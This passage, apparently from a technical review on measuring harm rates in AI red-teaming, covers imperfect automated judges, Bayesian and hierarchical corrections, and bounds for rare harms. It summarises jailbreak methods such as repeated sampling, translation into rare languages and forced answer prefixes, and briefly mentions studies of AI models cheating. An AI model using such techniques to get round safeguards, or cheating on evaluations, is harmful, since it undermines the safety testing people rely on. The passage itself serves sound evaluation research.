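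The formula assumes that every harmless response is equally likely to fool the judge. In practice, false flags may cluster on certain prompts, such as those whose refusals mention bombs, and the false success rate would then be lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case where the judge flags every answer to 1% of the prompts and none to the rest, the rate stays at 1% however many tries there are.

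Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried repetition on a real model. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no jailbreak at all. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any success. With 100 answers per request, the results were very different:

| Judge | Requests counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
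| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | 42% |

Some of the answers that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. But manual review also suggests that repetition produces real harmful answers, so a team can't dismiss all the extra successes as judge error.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test to see whether elaborate jailbreaks beat simple repetition. They sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 to each plain request, at a setting that makes its output very random, and got a success rate of 83%. An earlier study, using a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. Very random output is often incoherent, so false flags may have contributed to the 83%.

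Even several flags on a request don't prove that any response was harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, since one flag may easily be wrong. This helps if people read the responses or if the team compares the number of flags with the number of tries. One attack in that study makes up to 10,000 tries per request, and over that many tries a judge with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 100 responses even if all of them were harmless.

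Searching for the highest-scoring response makes this worse, because it favours responses that the judge overrates. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the judge on the whole procedure, including the choice of the best response, and using one judge to guide the attack and another to give the final verdict.

### Comparing models and attacks

A judge that errs equally on two models may still rank them correctly, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that equal errors can't be assumed, citing examples from the literature. In one, two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake on other models. In another, measured success rates fell as the tested model's answers grew longer, which could be due to the judge's errors as much as the model's safety. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model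 and each attack method.

The two Llama models show how unequal errors can mislead in either direction. The human labels found little difference between them.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier makes Llama-3 look safer because it misses more of that model's harmful answers. The moderation tool has the opposite effect because it wrongly flags 6.9% of Llama-3's harmless answers, compared with 2.2% of Llama-2's. After Wan and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons, the gap between the models was statistically significant with the moderation tool but not with the classifier. A significance test accounts only for sampling error, so a significant gap could still come from how the judge treats the two models rather than from a real difference between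 them.

Attack comparisons have the same weakness. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the search for refusal phrases and 2.7% according to Qwen3. They read the 50 answers selected for one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Another attack succeeded 0% of the time according to the trained classifier and 37.3% according to Qwen3. Qwen3 wasn't consistently stricter or more lenient than the other judges, so a team can't fix the comparison by adjusting every rate in the same direction.

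Judge error is less likely to overturn a finding when the difference between attacks is large. Wan and colleagues tested eight judges, and with every one, an attack that disables a model's refusals had a far higher measured success rate than the other attack in the study. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the judge.

### Ratios that survive missed cases

One reply to these objections applies to studies that compare groups and don't need exact rates. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,708 responses from nine models, most of them to politically sensitive images. Two language-model judges decided whether each response advanced the Chinese government's official narrative. On 200 responses that three people also labelled, both judges missed more than half of the positive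 cases but wrongly flagged very few others.

If a judge raises no false flags, its flag rate is its sensitivity times the true rate. If its sensitivity is the same in two groups, the ratio of their flag rates equals the ratio of their true rates. With true rates of 2% and 6% and a sensitivity of 45%, the flag rates are 0.9% and 2.7%, and the ratio is still 3. Yang and colleagues make this argument for odds ratios, where the outcome must also be rare in both groups.

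Claude Opus 4.7, one of the judges Yang and colleagues used, did not meet the condition of equal sensitivity. It missed all six positive cases from non-Chinese models but only 17 of the 35 from Chinese models. Its verdicts showed Chinese models advancing the official narrative 3.24 times as often as the others, while the human labels gave a ratio of 1.60. GPT-5.5 missed about half of the cases in each group, and its ratio was 1.61. Yang and colleagues treat the Opus ratio as an upper bound because its sensitivity differed between the groups, though six cases are too few to measure that difference well.

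False flags also have to be rare compared with true ones, which is a much stricter requirement than a low false positive rate. Opus wrongly flagged only three of the 159 negative cases (1.9%), but it flagged only 4.0% of all responses from non-Chinese models, so nearly half of those flags could be false. The judge in the running example would do worse. At harm rates of 1% and 3%, it would flag 5.85% and 7.55% of responses, so a threefold difference in harm would appear as a 1.3-fold difference in flags.

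### When people disagree about harm

Some of what these studies count as judge error is disagreement about what the judge should look for. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether its answer could cause harm, and they weigh the two differently by topic in their labelling guideline. Instructions for weapons or hacking count as harmful even if they would not work, but fake news counts only if it could plausibly do damage.

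Other studies define harmful answers differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an answer as harmful if it contains some relevant information, even with many caveats, and also counts malicious code that would not run. Timm and colleagues require specific guidance that someone could act on, and treat hedged or generic answers as harmless. A judge that flags a vague, hedged answer would be wrong only by Timm and colleagues' standard.

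The cutoff on a scale has a similar effect. Wan and colleagues had one judge rate responses from 1 to 5. From the same verdicts, they got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

People disagree even when they share a definition, especially if it calls for interpretation. The three raters in the study by Yang and colleagues agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a model had refused, but only 65.0% of the time on whether it had advanced the official narrative. With three raters and a yes-or-no question, 65.0% agreement means that all three gave the same answer on only about 95 of the 200 responses. On the rest, one rater's change of mind could have reversed the label used to score the judges.

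Human labeling mistakes are particularly damaging when harm is rare. Suppose people label every harmful response in the running example's campaign correctly but mistake 1% of the harmless ones for harmful. At a harm rate of 3.5%, they will label 70 responses harmful correctly and about 19 wrongly. If the judge's errors are unrelated to theirs, it will label nearly all of those 19 harmless, and its measured sensitivity will fall from 90% to 72% although the judge has not changed.

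A second reading can remove some of these errors. Timm and colleagues re-examined the 84 responses on which their judge and the first human labeller disagreed, without showing reviewers either verdict. The reviewers reversed 18 of the human labels, which lowered the judge's miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. They found that all five GPT-5.5 responses first counted as misses were harmless. But nobody re-examined the responses on which the judge and the first labeller agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain, and the final rates may be too low.

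A fairer check would have two people independently label a random sample of all the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge is probably wrong, unless both people lack the knowledge to assess the answer. Wan and colleagues note that a labeller who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. If the two people disagree because they read the policy differently, the team can report the harm rate under each reading until the policy's writers choose one.

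## Estimating the rate when error rates and the base rate are both uncertain

A judge's error rates can differ between models, attacks and topics, and a team usually estimates them from a few hundred labels. The Rogan-Gladen interval accounts for sampling error in those labels, but it can extend below zero and doesn't use anything the team already knew about the harm rate. A Bayesian model treats the harm rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate as unknown and estimates them together.

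### The joint model

The model needs a prior for each unknown, which is a probability distribution that describes what the team believed before it saw the data. It then has one line for each count in the running example:

- flags in the campaign (160) ~ Binomial(2,000, flag rate)
- flags among harmful calibration outputs (90) ~ Binomial(100, sensitivity)
- flags among harmless calibration outputs (20) ~ Binomial(400, false positive rate)

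The symbol ~ means "has the distribution". A binomial distribution gives the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries. The other three unknowns determine the flag rate through the equation that the Rogan-Gladen correction solves, so the flag rate is not a fourth unknown.

A short simulation can fit the model:

1. Draw a harm rate from its prior.
2. Draw a sensitivity and a false positive rate that fit the calibration set. If every value was equally likely beforehand, these come from Beta(91, 11) and Beta(21, 381). Beta(a, b) is a distribution between 0 and 1 with mean a/(a + b).
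3. Calculate the flag rate that the three numbers imply, and the probability of getting exactly 160 flags in 2,000 responses at that rate.
4. Repeat many thousands of times and weight each draw by that probability. The weighted draws form the posterior.

Every draw has a harm rate between 0 and 1, so the posterior stays in that range too. The table gives the results for three priors on the harm rate.

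| Prior on the harm rate | Prior mean | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Probability that the harm rate is below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), every rate equally likely | 50% | 3.4% | 0.7% to 6.0% | 87% |
| Beta(5, 95) | 5% | 3.8% | 1.8% to 5.9% | 87% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 1.7% | 0.1% to 4.3% | 99% |

The top row is close to the Rogan-Gladen result of 3.5%, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.3%. In the bottom row, the prior halves the estimate. With fewer harmful outputs to account for the 160 flags, the estimated false positive rate rises from about 5.2% to 6.3%, which is still plausible given only 400 harmless calibration outputs. A team should therefore report results under more than one prior and explain where each came from, so that readers can tell a prior based on evidence, such as earlier tests of a similar model, from one that mostly reflects the developer's confidence in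 its own model.

The Bayesian model also keeps the estimated harm rate above zero when there are few flags. With 80 flags, Rogan-Gladen gave a harm rate of −1.2%. With the prior that treats every rate as equally likely, the Bayesian model gives a posterior mean of 0.6% and puts 95% of the probability below about 1.6%.

The best estimate was that about 40% of the 160 flags are right, but the same draws give a 95% interval for that share of about 6% to a little over 60%, so the team knows little about whether any individual flag is right.

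### One flagged output and many

When the base rate is uncertain but the judge's error rates are known, applying Bayes' rule to the mean base rate gives the probability that a single flagged output is harmful. A common mistake is to average the probabilities calculated at each possible base rate. Suppose the base rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, and the judge has a known sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. A flagged output is 1.8% likely to be harmful at the lower base rate and 25.9% likely at the higher one. Averaging the two gives 13.8%, but the correct probability is 15.4%, calculated from the mean base rate of 1%.

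The simple average is wrong because it still treats the two base rates as equally likely after the flag. The judge flags 5.1% of outputs if the base rate is low and 6.6% if it is high, so a flag raises the probability of the high base rate from 50% to 56.5%. Weighting the two probabilities of harm by 43.5% and 56.5% gives 15.4%. So for a single output, only the mean of the base rate matters. Likewise, only the means of the judge's error rates matter if the team's beliefs about them are independent of its beliefs about the base rate.

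With many outputs, the number of flags is also evidence about the base rate. Among 2,000 outputs, the judge would flag about 102 at the lower base rate and 132 at the higher one. If it flags 132, the higher base rate becomes about 79 times as probable as the lower one, and each flagged output is 25.5% likely to be harmful. If it flags 102, each is 2.2% likely to be harmful. Using the mean base rate would give 15.4% in both cases.

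The mean is also a poor estimate of the number of harmful outputs. In this example, the 2,000 outputs contain about 2 or about 38 harmful ones, depending on the base rate, and the mean of 20 is unlikely under either.

These updates assume the team knows the error rates. The two expected flag rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points, and the false positive rate estimated from the running example's calibration set has a standard error of 1.1 points. With that much uncertainty, a count of 132 flags would be much weaker evidence for the higher base rate.

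### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A well-known example of this problem is a COVID-19 antibody survey from April 2020. Researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and 50 tests (1.5%) came back positive. After adjusting for the sample's demographics, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. Their estimate implied that the virus killed a much smaller share of infected people than other studies had suggested.

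Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the data with the joint model above. The test had correctly classified 399 of 401 known negative samples and 103 of 122 known positive samples. They treated all values of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as equally likely beforehand, and got a 95% interval for prevalence of 0% to 1.8%.

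The interval reaches zero because the false positive rate might have been as high as 1.5%, enough to produce all 50 positives. The best estimate was 2 in 401, or 0.5%, but a test with a rate of 1.5% would give two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the posterior for these data has a second peak at zero. Methods that approximate the posterior around the best estimate can miss that peak and give an interval that is too narrow.

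The survey's researchers later added more validation data, for a total of 13 studies of specificity and three of sensitivity, and pooled the data as if the test performed identically in every study. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that their revised estimate before demographic weighting was 1.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.8%.

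Gelman and Carpenter instead let the error rates vary from study to study. With a weak prior on how much they vary, the interval for prevalence ran from 0% to 16%. The upper end was that high because three studies are too few to show how much sensitivity varies, and the weak prior left open the possibility that the test had caught only a tenth of infections in Santa Clara. A stronger prior, under which sensitivity in a new study would usually fall between 78% and 87%, narrowed the interval to 0.1% to 2.1%.

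Gelman and Carpenter's method depends so heavily on its priors that one could question its usefulness. They reply that other methods involve the same choices but make them less visible. Pooling the studies, for example, amounts to assuming with certainty that the error rates never vary. They conclude only that the data fit both an infection rate near zero and the original claims, not that nobody was infected.

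A red team that uses error rates from earlier models is in a similar position. Suppose the false positive rate in the running example typically varies between models by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction. The 95% interval for the corrected harm rate then widens from ±2.8 percentage points to about ±4.2 and includes zero.

*Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests* (2020) points out that errors in the assumed sensitivity and specificity affect every group in the same direction, so a difference between groups can be more certain than either group's level. Suppose the judge flags 8% of one model's 2,000 responses and 12% of another's. The corrected harm rates are 3.5% and 8.2%, each uncertain by nearly three points, but the difference of 4.7 points is uncertain by only about 2.2. This holds only if the judge has the same error rates on both models, and Fiedler's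 results on exam questions show that this assumption can fail.

### What flags alone cannot show

Without human labels, we observe only the flag rate, which depends on three unknowns: the harm rate, the judge's false positive rate and its miss rate. A flag rate of 8% could mean that no responses are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 8% of them, or that all are harmful and the judge misses 92%. Judging more responses would give a more precise estimate of the flag rate but couldn't separate these explanations. In statistical terms, the data don't identify the harm rate.

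One response is to state which error rates are plausible and calculate the range of harm rates they allow. The ranges below treat the 8% flag rate as exact.

| Assumption about the judge | Possible harm rates |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| Sensitivity of at least 80% | 0% to 10% |
| Sensitivity of at least 80%, false positive rate of at most 5% | 3.2% to 10% |
| Sensitivity of at least 80%, false positive rate between 4% and 6% | 2.1% to 5.3% |

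*Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* recommends this kind of bounding for medical tests, because the chance that a person with a positive result has been ill is often hard to measure. Bounds don't show which values inside the range are more likely.

Putting priors on the error rates produces a single posterior distribution. But if the labels are missing, much of the result depends on the prior, however many responses the team collects. Two teams with different priors on the false positive rate could judge a million responses and still disagree about the harm rate.

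Additional judges can sometimes replace human labels. If two judges assess responses from two populations with different harm rates, their combined verdicts give six independent frequencies, enough to estimate the six unknowns: the harm rate in each population and each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. This works only if the judges err independently and each judge has the same error rates in both populations. Language-model judges often make the same mistakes, so a few hundred human labels are usually safer.

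### Sharing information across prompts, attacks and judges

The binomial line for the 160 flags assumes that the 2,000 responses are independent. If they are 20 answers to each of 100 prompts, they probably aren't, because some prompts draw harmful answers far more often than others. Suppose the correlation between verdicts on two answers to the same prompt is 0.3. The 2,000 responses then estimate the flag rate on prompts like these only as precisely as 2,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 300, independent responses would. The 95% interval for the corrected harm rate widens from 2.8 percentage points either side to about 4.4.

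The simplest way to model differences between prompts is to give each prompt its own unknown rate. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues did this for refusals in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025). They sent GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, and told the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here is a". When the model always chose its most probable next word, it refused 98 of the 100. They then sampled 50 answers per prompt with normal randomness. The most probable number of prompts with a refusal rate above 95% was 94, and there was at least one prompt that the model almost never refused.

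Their prior favoured refusal rates near 0 or 1. Even so, ten refusals in ten answers give only about a 70% probability that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, while 50 in 50 give about 98%. A single answer per prompt is very weak evidence of how reliable the refusals are.

Longjohn and colleagues treat the labels as correct, so their intervals cover the randomness of the model's answers but not a judge's mistakes. This matters for harm rates because the running example's judge is expected to wrongly flag one of 20 answers to a harmless prompt, so a prompt with one flag in 20 may be harmless. They also estimate each prompt separately and leave sharing information between similar prompts to future work.

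A hierarchical model shares that information by assuming that the rates for individual prompts or attacks come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the data. Suppose flag rates across many attacks follow Beta(2, 23), with a mean of 8%, and a new attack gets 3 flags in 10 tries. Its raw rate is 30%, but its estimated rate is (2 + 3) ÷ (25 + 10), or 14%. With 30 flags in 100 tries, the estimate would be 26%. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The more data there is on an attack, the less its estimate moves towards the mean.

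Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), software for analysing test results with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions, questions within topics and topics within benchmarks. According to the institute's announcement, a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so samples are often too small for standard methods. In one example, AI agents solved some tasks every time and others never. A model that let success rates vary between tasks fitted these results better than a binomial model that did not. Red-team results would show the same pattern if some prompts always worked and others never did.

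*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with simpler methods. Methods that ignored the levels gave biased estimates, which could make two AI models look different when they weren't. Resampling whole groups of related results accounts for the levels, but its estimates shifted a good deal with the amount of data. On agent tasks, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

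Hierarchical models require prompts to be sorted into groups. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts automatically by similarity of wording and assume that every prompt in a group has the same success rate. On four sets of attacks from Garak, a security testing tool, they found that treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. When predicting results on held-out prompts, their method had an average error 4% to 73% lower than models without groups.

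The grouping can change which model looks safer. In an attack that uses terminal control codes, the plain success rate was 31% against the model Mamba and 21% against the model Pythia. With automatic groups based on one measure of similarity, the rates were 26% and 24%. With groups that people assigned, they were 20% and 23%, making Mamba look safer.

Part of this change comes from a different definition of the rate. Llewellyn and colleagues count every group equally, so 50 near-copies of one prompt together count as much as one unusual prompt. That makes sense if the copies are an accident of how someone built the test, but not if real attackers would use that kind of prompt most often. Their intervals describe the average over the groups in the test and don't cover kinds of attack that the test left out.

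An analysis can pool information across judges in the same way. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model each score as the sum of several effects on a hidden scale, including the strictness of the judge, the AI model that wrote the answer and the difficulty of the item. Further terms show whether a judge favours a particular AI model or treats certain items differently. They draw each human judge's strictness from one common distribution and each automated judge's from another, so a person who labels only a few responses still contributes to the comparison between the two groups.

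In one of their examples, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero. According to the model, most of the disagreement came from people consistently giving higher scores than the automated graders, and agreement rose substantially after the model adjusted for each grader's average strictness. All their examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how real judges behave.

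A stricter judge flags more responses, both harmful and harmless, but two equally strict judges can differ in how often they miss harmful responses and how often they flag harmless ones. Correcting a harm rate therefore takes more than a measure of strictness. To estimate the two kinds of error separately, the model must include each response's true label as another variable, with enough human labels to constrain it.

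### Testing whether harm is below a limit

Evaluators often need to know only whether the harm rate is below a permitted limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) present a pass-or-fail test for this that uses a judge's verdicts. The null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, and the model passes only if its flag rate is low enough to reject that hypothesis.

The procedure has three steps:

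1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate from human labels.
2. Convert the permitted harm rate into a flag rate, using the same equation as before. For a limit of 5%, the judge in the running example should flag 5% + 0.85 × 5%, or 9.25%.
3. Subtract a safety margin, and pass the model if its flag rate is below the result. For a test that should pass at most 5% of models at the limit, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, including the sampling error in the calibration set.

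| Permitted harm rate | Equivalent flag rate | Cutoff after the margin | Result for a flag rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 3.9% | Fail |
| 5% | 9.3% | 7.2% | Fail |
| 10% | 13.5% | 11.4% | Pass |

The lowest limit the running example's model could pass is about 6%. It fails at 5%, even though its estimated harm rate is 3.5%, because the data don't rule out 5% firmly enough. With a prior mean of 1%, the Bayesian model gave a 99% probability that the harm rate was below 5%. The test doesn't allow such a prior, so an optimistic developer can't use one to get a pass.

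A model meets the 1% limit only if this judge flags fewer than 3.9% of its responses. The judge flags about 5% of responses even from a model that is never harmful, so such a model would pass only about 17% of the time. A failed test therefore doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

Feng and colleagues prove a weaker result than the finite-sample guarantee they claim. Their theorem bounds the chance of passing an unsafe model by the chosen 5% plus a remainder, whose size they don't give, that shrinks as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures or tiny calibration sets, and suggest exact binomial bounds for those cases.

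The guarantee also fails if the team tries several judges and picks one using the same labels it used to set the cutoff. The team will then pass too many unsafe models, so Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data.

If a team reuses one calibration set for many models, any error in the estimated false positive rate also affects every model it tests. Suppose the true false positive rate is 5% but the set happens to show 7%. The cutoff for a 5% limit then rises from 7.2% to 8.8%, and a model with a harm rate of exactly 5% would pass about 26% of the time. The guarantee also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the calibration set and the new model.

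The judge may not help. Feng and colleagues give a condition under which their test is more likely than one using only the human labels to pass a safe model. The condition assumes that those labels come from a random sample of the model's responses. In the running example, with a limit of 5%, the judge's false positive rate would have to be about 2% or lower. If that rate were 5%, the team would do better to ignore the judge. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chat responses, Feng and colleagues' test kept false passes near the intended 5%, but methods based on prediction-powered inference usually passed more of the safe models.

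### Limiting the judge's possible errors

Shen and colleagues use constrained maximum likelihood to keep the judge's estimated error rates within set bounds. This is a compromise between a full prior and no prior. It treats all values inside the bounds equally before seeing the data and rules out values outside them, whereas a Beta prior would only make the outside values less likely.

The method also uses the human labels to estimate the harm rate directly, so it assumes they come from a random sample of the campaign. In the running example, this means using the later sample of 500 random responses instead of the original calibration set. In that sample, the judge flagged 20 of 22 harmful responses and 30 of 478 harmless ones. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals as bounds, which here are about 80% to 95% for sensitivity and 5.2% to 7.8% for the false positive rate.

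If the judge's true false positive rate is 5%, as in the original calibration set, these bounds narrowly exclude it. That isn't unusual, since a 75% interval misses the true value about one time in four. Narrower bounds reduce the variance of the estimate but miss the true value more often.

Shen and colleagues prove two results for a simpler case, where the team fixes both error rates at exact values. If the values are right, the estimate has no bias in large samples and a lower variance than the unconstrained maximum likelihood estimate. If they are wrong, the variance still shrinks as the team collects more data, but the bias never disappears.

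As with Rogan-Gladen, an error in the false positive rate changes the estimate much more than an error in the sensitivity when harm is rare. In the running example, with 500 labelled responses and 2,000 unlabelled ones, setting the false positive rate at 7% when it is really 5% lowers the estimated harm rate from about 3.5% to 2.2%. An error of the same size in the sensitivity changes the estimate by only about 0.05 percentage points.

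With very few labels, even a wrong constraint can be worth having, because the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias. For the two-point error in the false positive rate, the break-even point under their formula is about 300 responses, 60 of them with human labels. With more data than that, the team would get a smaller average squared error without the constraint.

Shen and colleagues recommend using the method with intervals instead of exact values, but these proofs don't cover that use. The theory also doesn't account for the intervals coming from the same human labels that go into the likelihood. The method worked well in their experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that an estimate is close to the true harm rate or that a model is below a safety limit.

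## Rare harms and tests that find nothing

Some of the harms that worry developers most, such as real help with a biological weapon, may occur in at most one in 10,000 responses. A test of a few hundred prompts will then usually find nothing, and the developer has to work out what that result implies about the true rate of harm.

### The rule of three

Suppose a team makes 520 independent attempts, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and a perfect judge finds no harm in the responses. If the harm rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^520. At a harm rate of 1%, that probability is 0.5%, so a rate of 1% is hard to believe. At a rate of 0.1%, it is 59%, so the result fits that rate quite well.

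The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 attempts, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for small rates the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

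The same arithmetic applies to recent AI safety reports. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "Zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study that found no cases of a certain kind of cheating in 2,800 runs, which puts the upper bound at 0.11%. Another is a 0.0% figure in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. A reader needs the number of runs to turn such a figure into a bound. A clean result also gives no lower bound above zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so 520 clean attempts can't distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a billion.

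An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate in later calculations. Suppose a team tests 20 categories of harm with 520 attempts each and finds nothing. Adding the 20 upper bounds gives a total of up to 0.115 expected harmful responses from one attempt in each category. But if the total were that high, finding nothing in all 20 categories would be almost impossible. The 95% upper bound on the total is only about 0.006. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns in general that bounds meant to be cautious can backfire in this way, and recommends using the full posterior distribution with a prior that reflects existing knowledge.

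The choice of prior matters because the data provide so little information. With a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, 520 clean attempts give a posterior mean of 0.19%. Another common "uninformative" prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives 0.10%.

### Adding the judge's errors

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm as well as how many patients it followed. A red team's thoroughness depends mostly on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge never flags a harmless response, the probability of no flags in n attempts is (1 − sensitivity × p)^n, so the upper bound on p is the bound for a perfect judge divided by the sensitivity. With no flags in 520 attempts, the bound rises from 0.57% to 0.64% if the judge catches 90% of harmful responses, and to 2.9% if it catches 20%.

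The 20% sensitivity is itself an estimate. If it came from a test in which the judge caught two of ten harmful responses, its 95% interval would start at about 2.5%. At that value, the bound on the harm rate would be 23%.

With a 5% false positive rate, the judge in the running example would raise about 26 false flags in 520 attempts on a model that never produced any harm. If it raised none, it would be sensible to conclude that its false positive rate on these responses is below 5%.

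As harm becomes rarer, the flag rate approaches the false positive rate and stays there. Consider a million responses with a harm rate of one in 10,000:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

There are about 555 false flags for each real one. The flag rate is 5.0085%, compared with 5% for a model that is never harmful. Even if the team knew the false positive rate exactly, it would need about 18 million responses before this difference reached 1.645 standard errors, the margin in the pass-or-fail test that Feng and colleagues proposed. In practice, the team has to estimate the false positive rate, and an error of 0.01 percentage points in that estimate would be larger than the difference.

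Animal health officials face the same problem when they try to show that a region is free of a disease. Some healthy animals test positive, so officials set a maximum number of positives that they will attribute to test error. According to *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, underestimating the test's specificity makes this maximum too high, so officials may wrongly declare the region disease-free. A red team that overestimates its judge's false positive rate would similarly dismiss real harm as judge error.

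Human review of the flags removes this floor. If people read every flagged response and make no mistakes, the false flags disappear and the combined procedure has the judge's sensitivity of 90%. To get the upper bound down to one in 10,000, the team would need about 33,300 responses with no confirmed harm, and people would have to read about 1,700 flags.

Reviewing the flagged responses doesn't recover the ten harmful ones that the judge missed. Those are scattered among nearly 950,000 unflagged responses, and reviewers would have to read about a quarter of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The team has to measure the judge's sensitivity on other data, as it would for any well-defended model.

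### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence in a clean result as a likelihood ratio. One hypothesis is that the harm rate has an elevated value p. The other is that it has an acceptable value r × p, where r is less than 1. After n independent trials without harm:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − r × p)]^n

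A ratio below 1 favours the acceptable rate. Suppose the acceptable rate is half the elevated one and both hypotheses are equally likely beforehand. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean trials give a ratio of 0.07, which lowers the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

Kaur's term for the most that any single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget is the evidential ceiling. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the strongest possible evidence of safety, so its likelihood ratio sets the ceiling. Solving for n gives the number of trials needed to reach a target ratio:

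n ≈ −ln(target ratio) ÷ [p × (1 − r)]

The table shows how quickly this number grows, again with an acceptable rate of half the elevated one.

| Elevated harm rate | Chance that 520 trials find nothing | Clean trials for a 95% upper bound at this rate | Clean trials for a tenfold shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
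| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for measuring a harm rate of 1% but far too few for measuring a rate of one in 10,000.

The formula also gives the lowest rate at which a test of a given size can be informative. If developers can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds that the rate is elevated when the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000. For a clean result to cut the odds tenfold, the elevated rate must be at least about one in 22,000. Kaur doesn't say which harms fall below these limits, because nobody has good estimates of how often models help with weapons of mass destruction. If a harm does fall below them, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for it and rely on other kinds of evidence.

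The target ratio depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the ratio has to be 0.01 or lower. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

These limits also depend on which two rates the team compares. Raising the acceptable rate from half the elevated rate to 90% of it increases the number of trials about fivefold, while lowering it to zero cuts the number by half. Kaur takes the rates as given and acknowledges that published estimates for leading models are sparse. A team that uses the formula to decide how large a test to run has to justify the rates it puts in.

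Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful response. With 520 trials and an acceptable rate of half the elevated one, this happens when the elevated rate is above 0.133%. But above 0.267%, one harmful response also favors the acceptable rate, because the elevated rate would usually produce more than one. So the two results favor different rates, with the clean result stronger, only when the elevated rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%.

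### Separating safe models from unsafe ones

A skilled attacker can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the probabilities that a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model (q1) and from a safe one (q0). If n independent trials elicit no harm, the likelihood ratio is then [(1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0)]^n.

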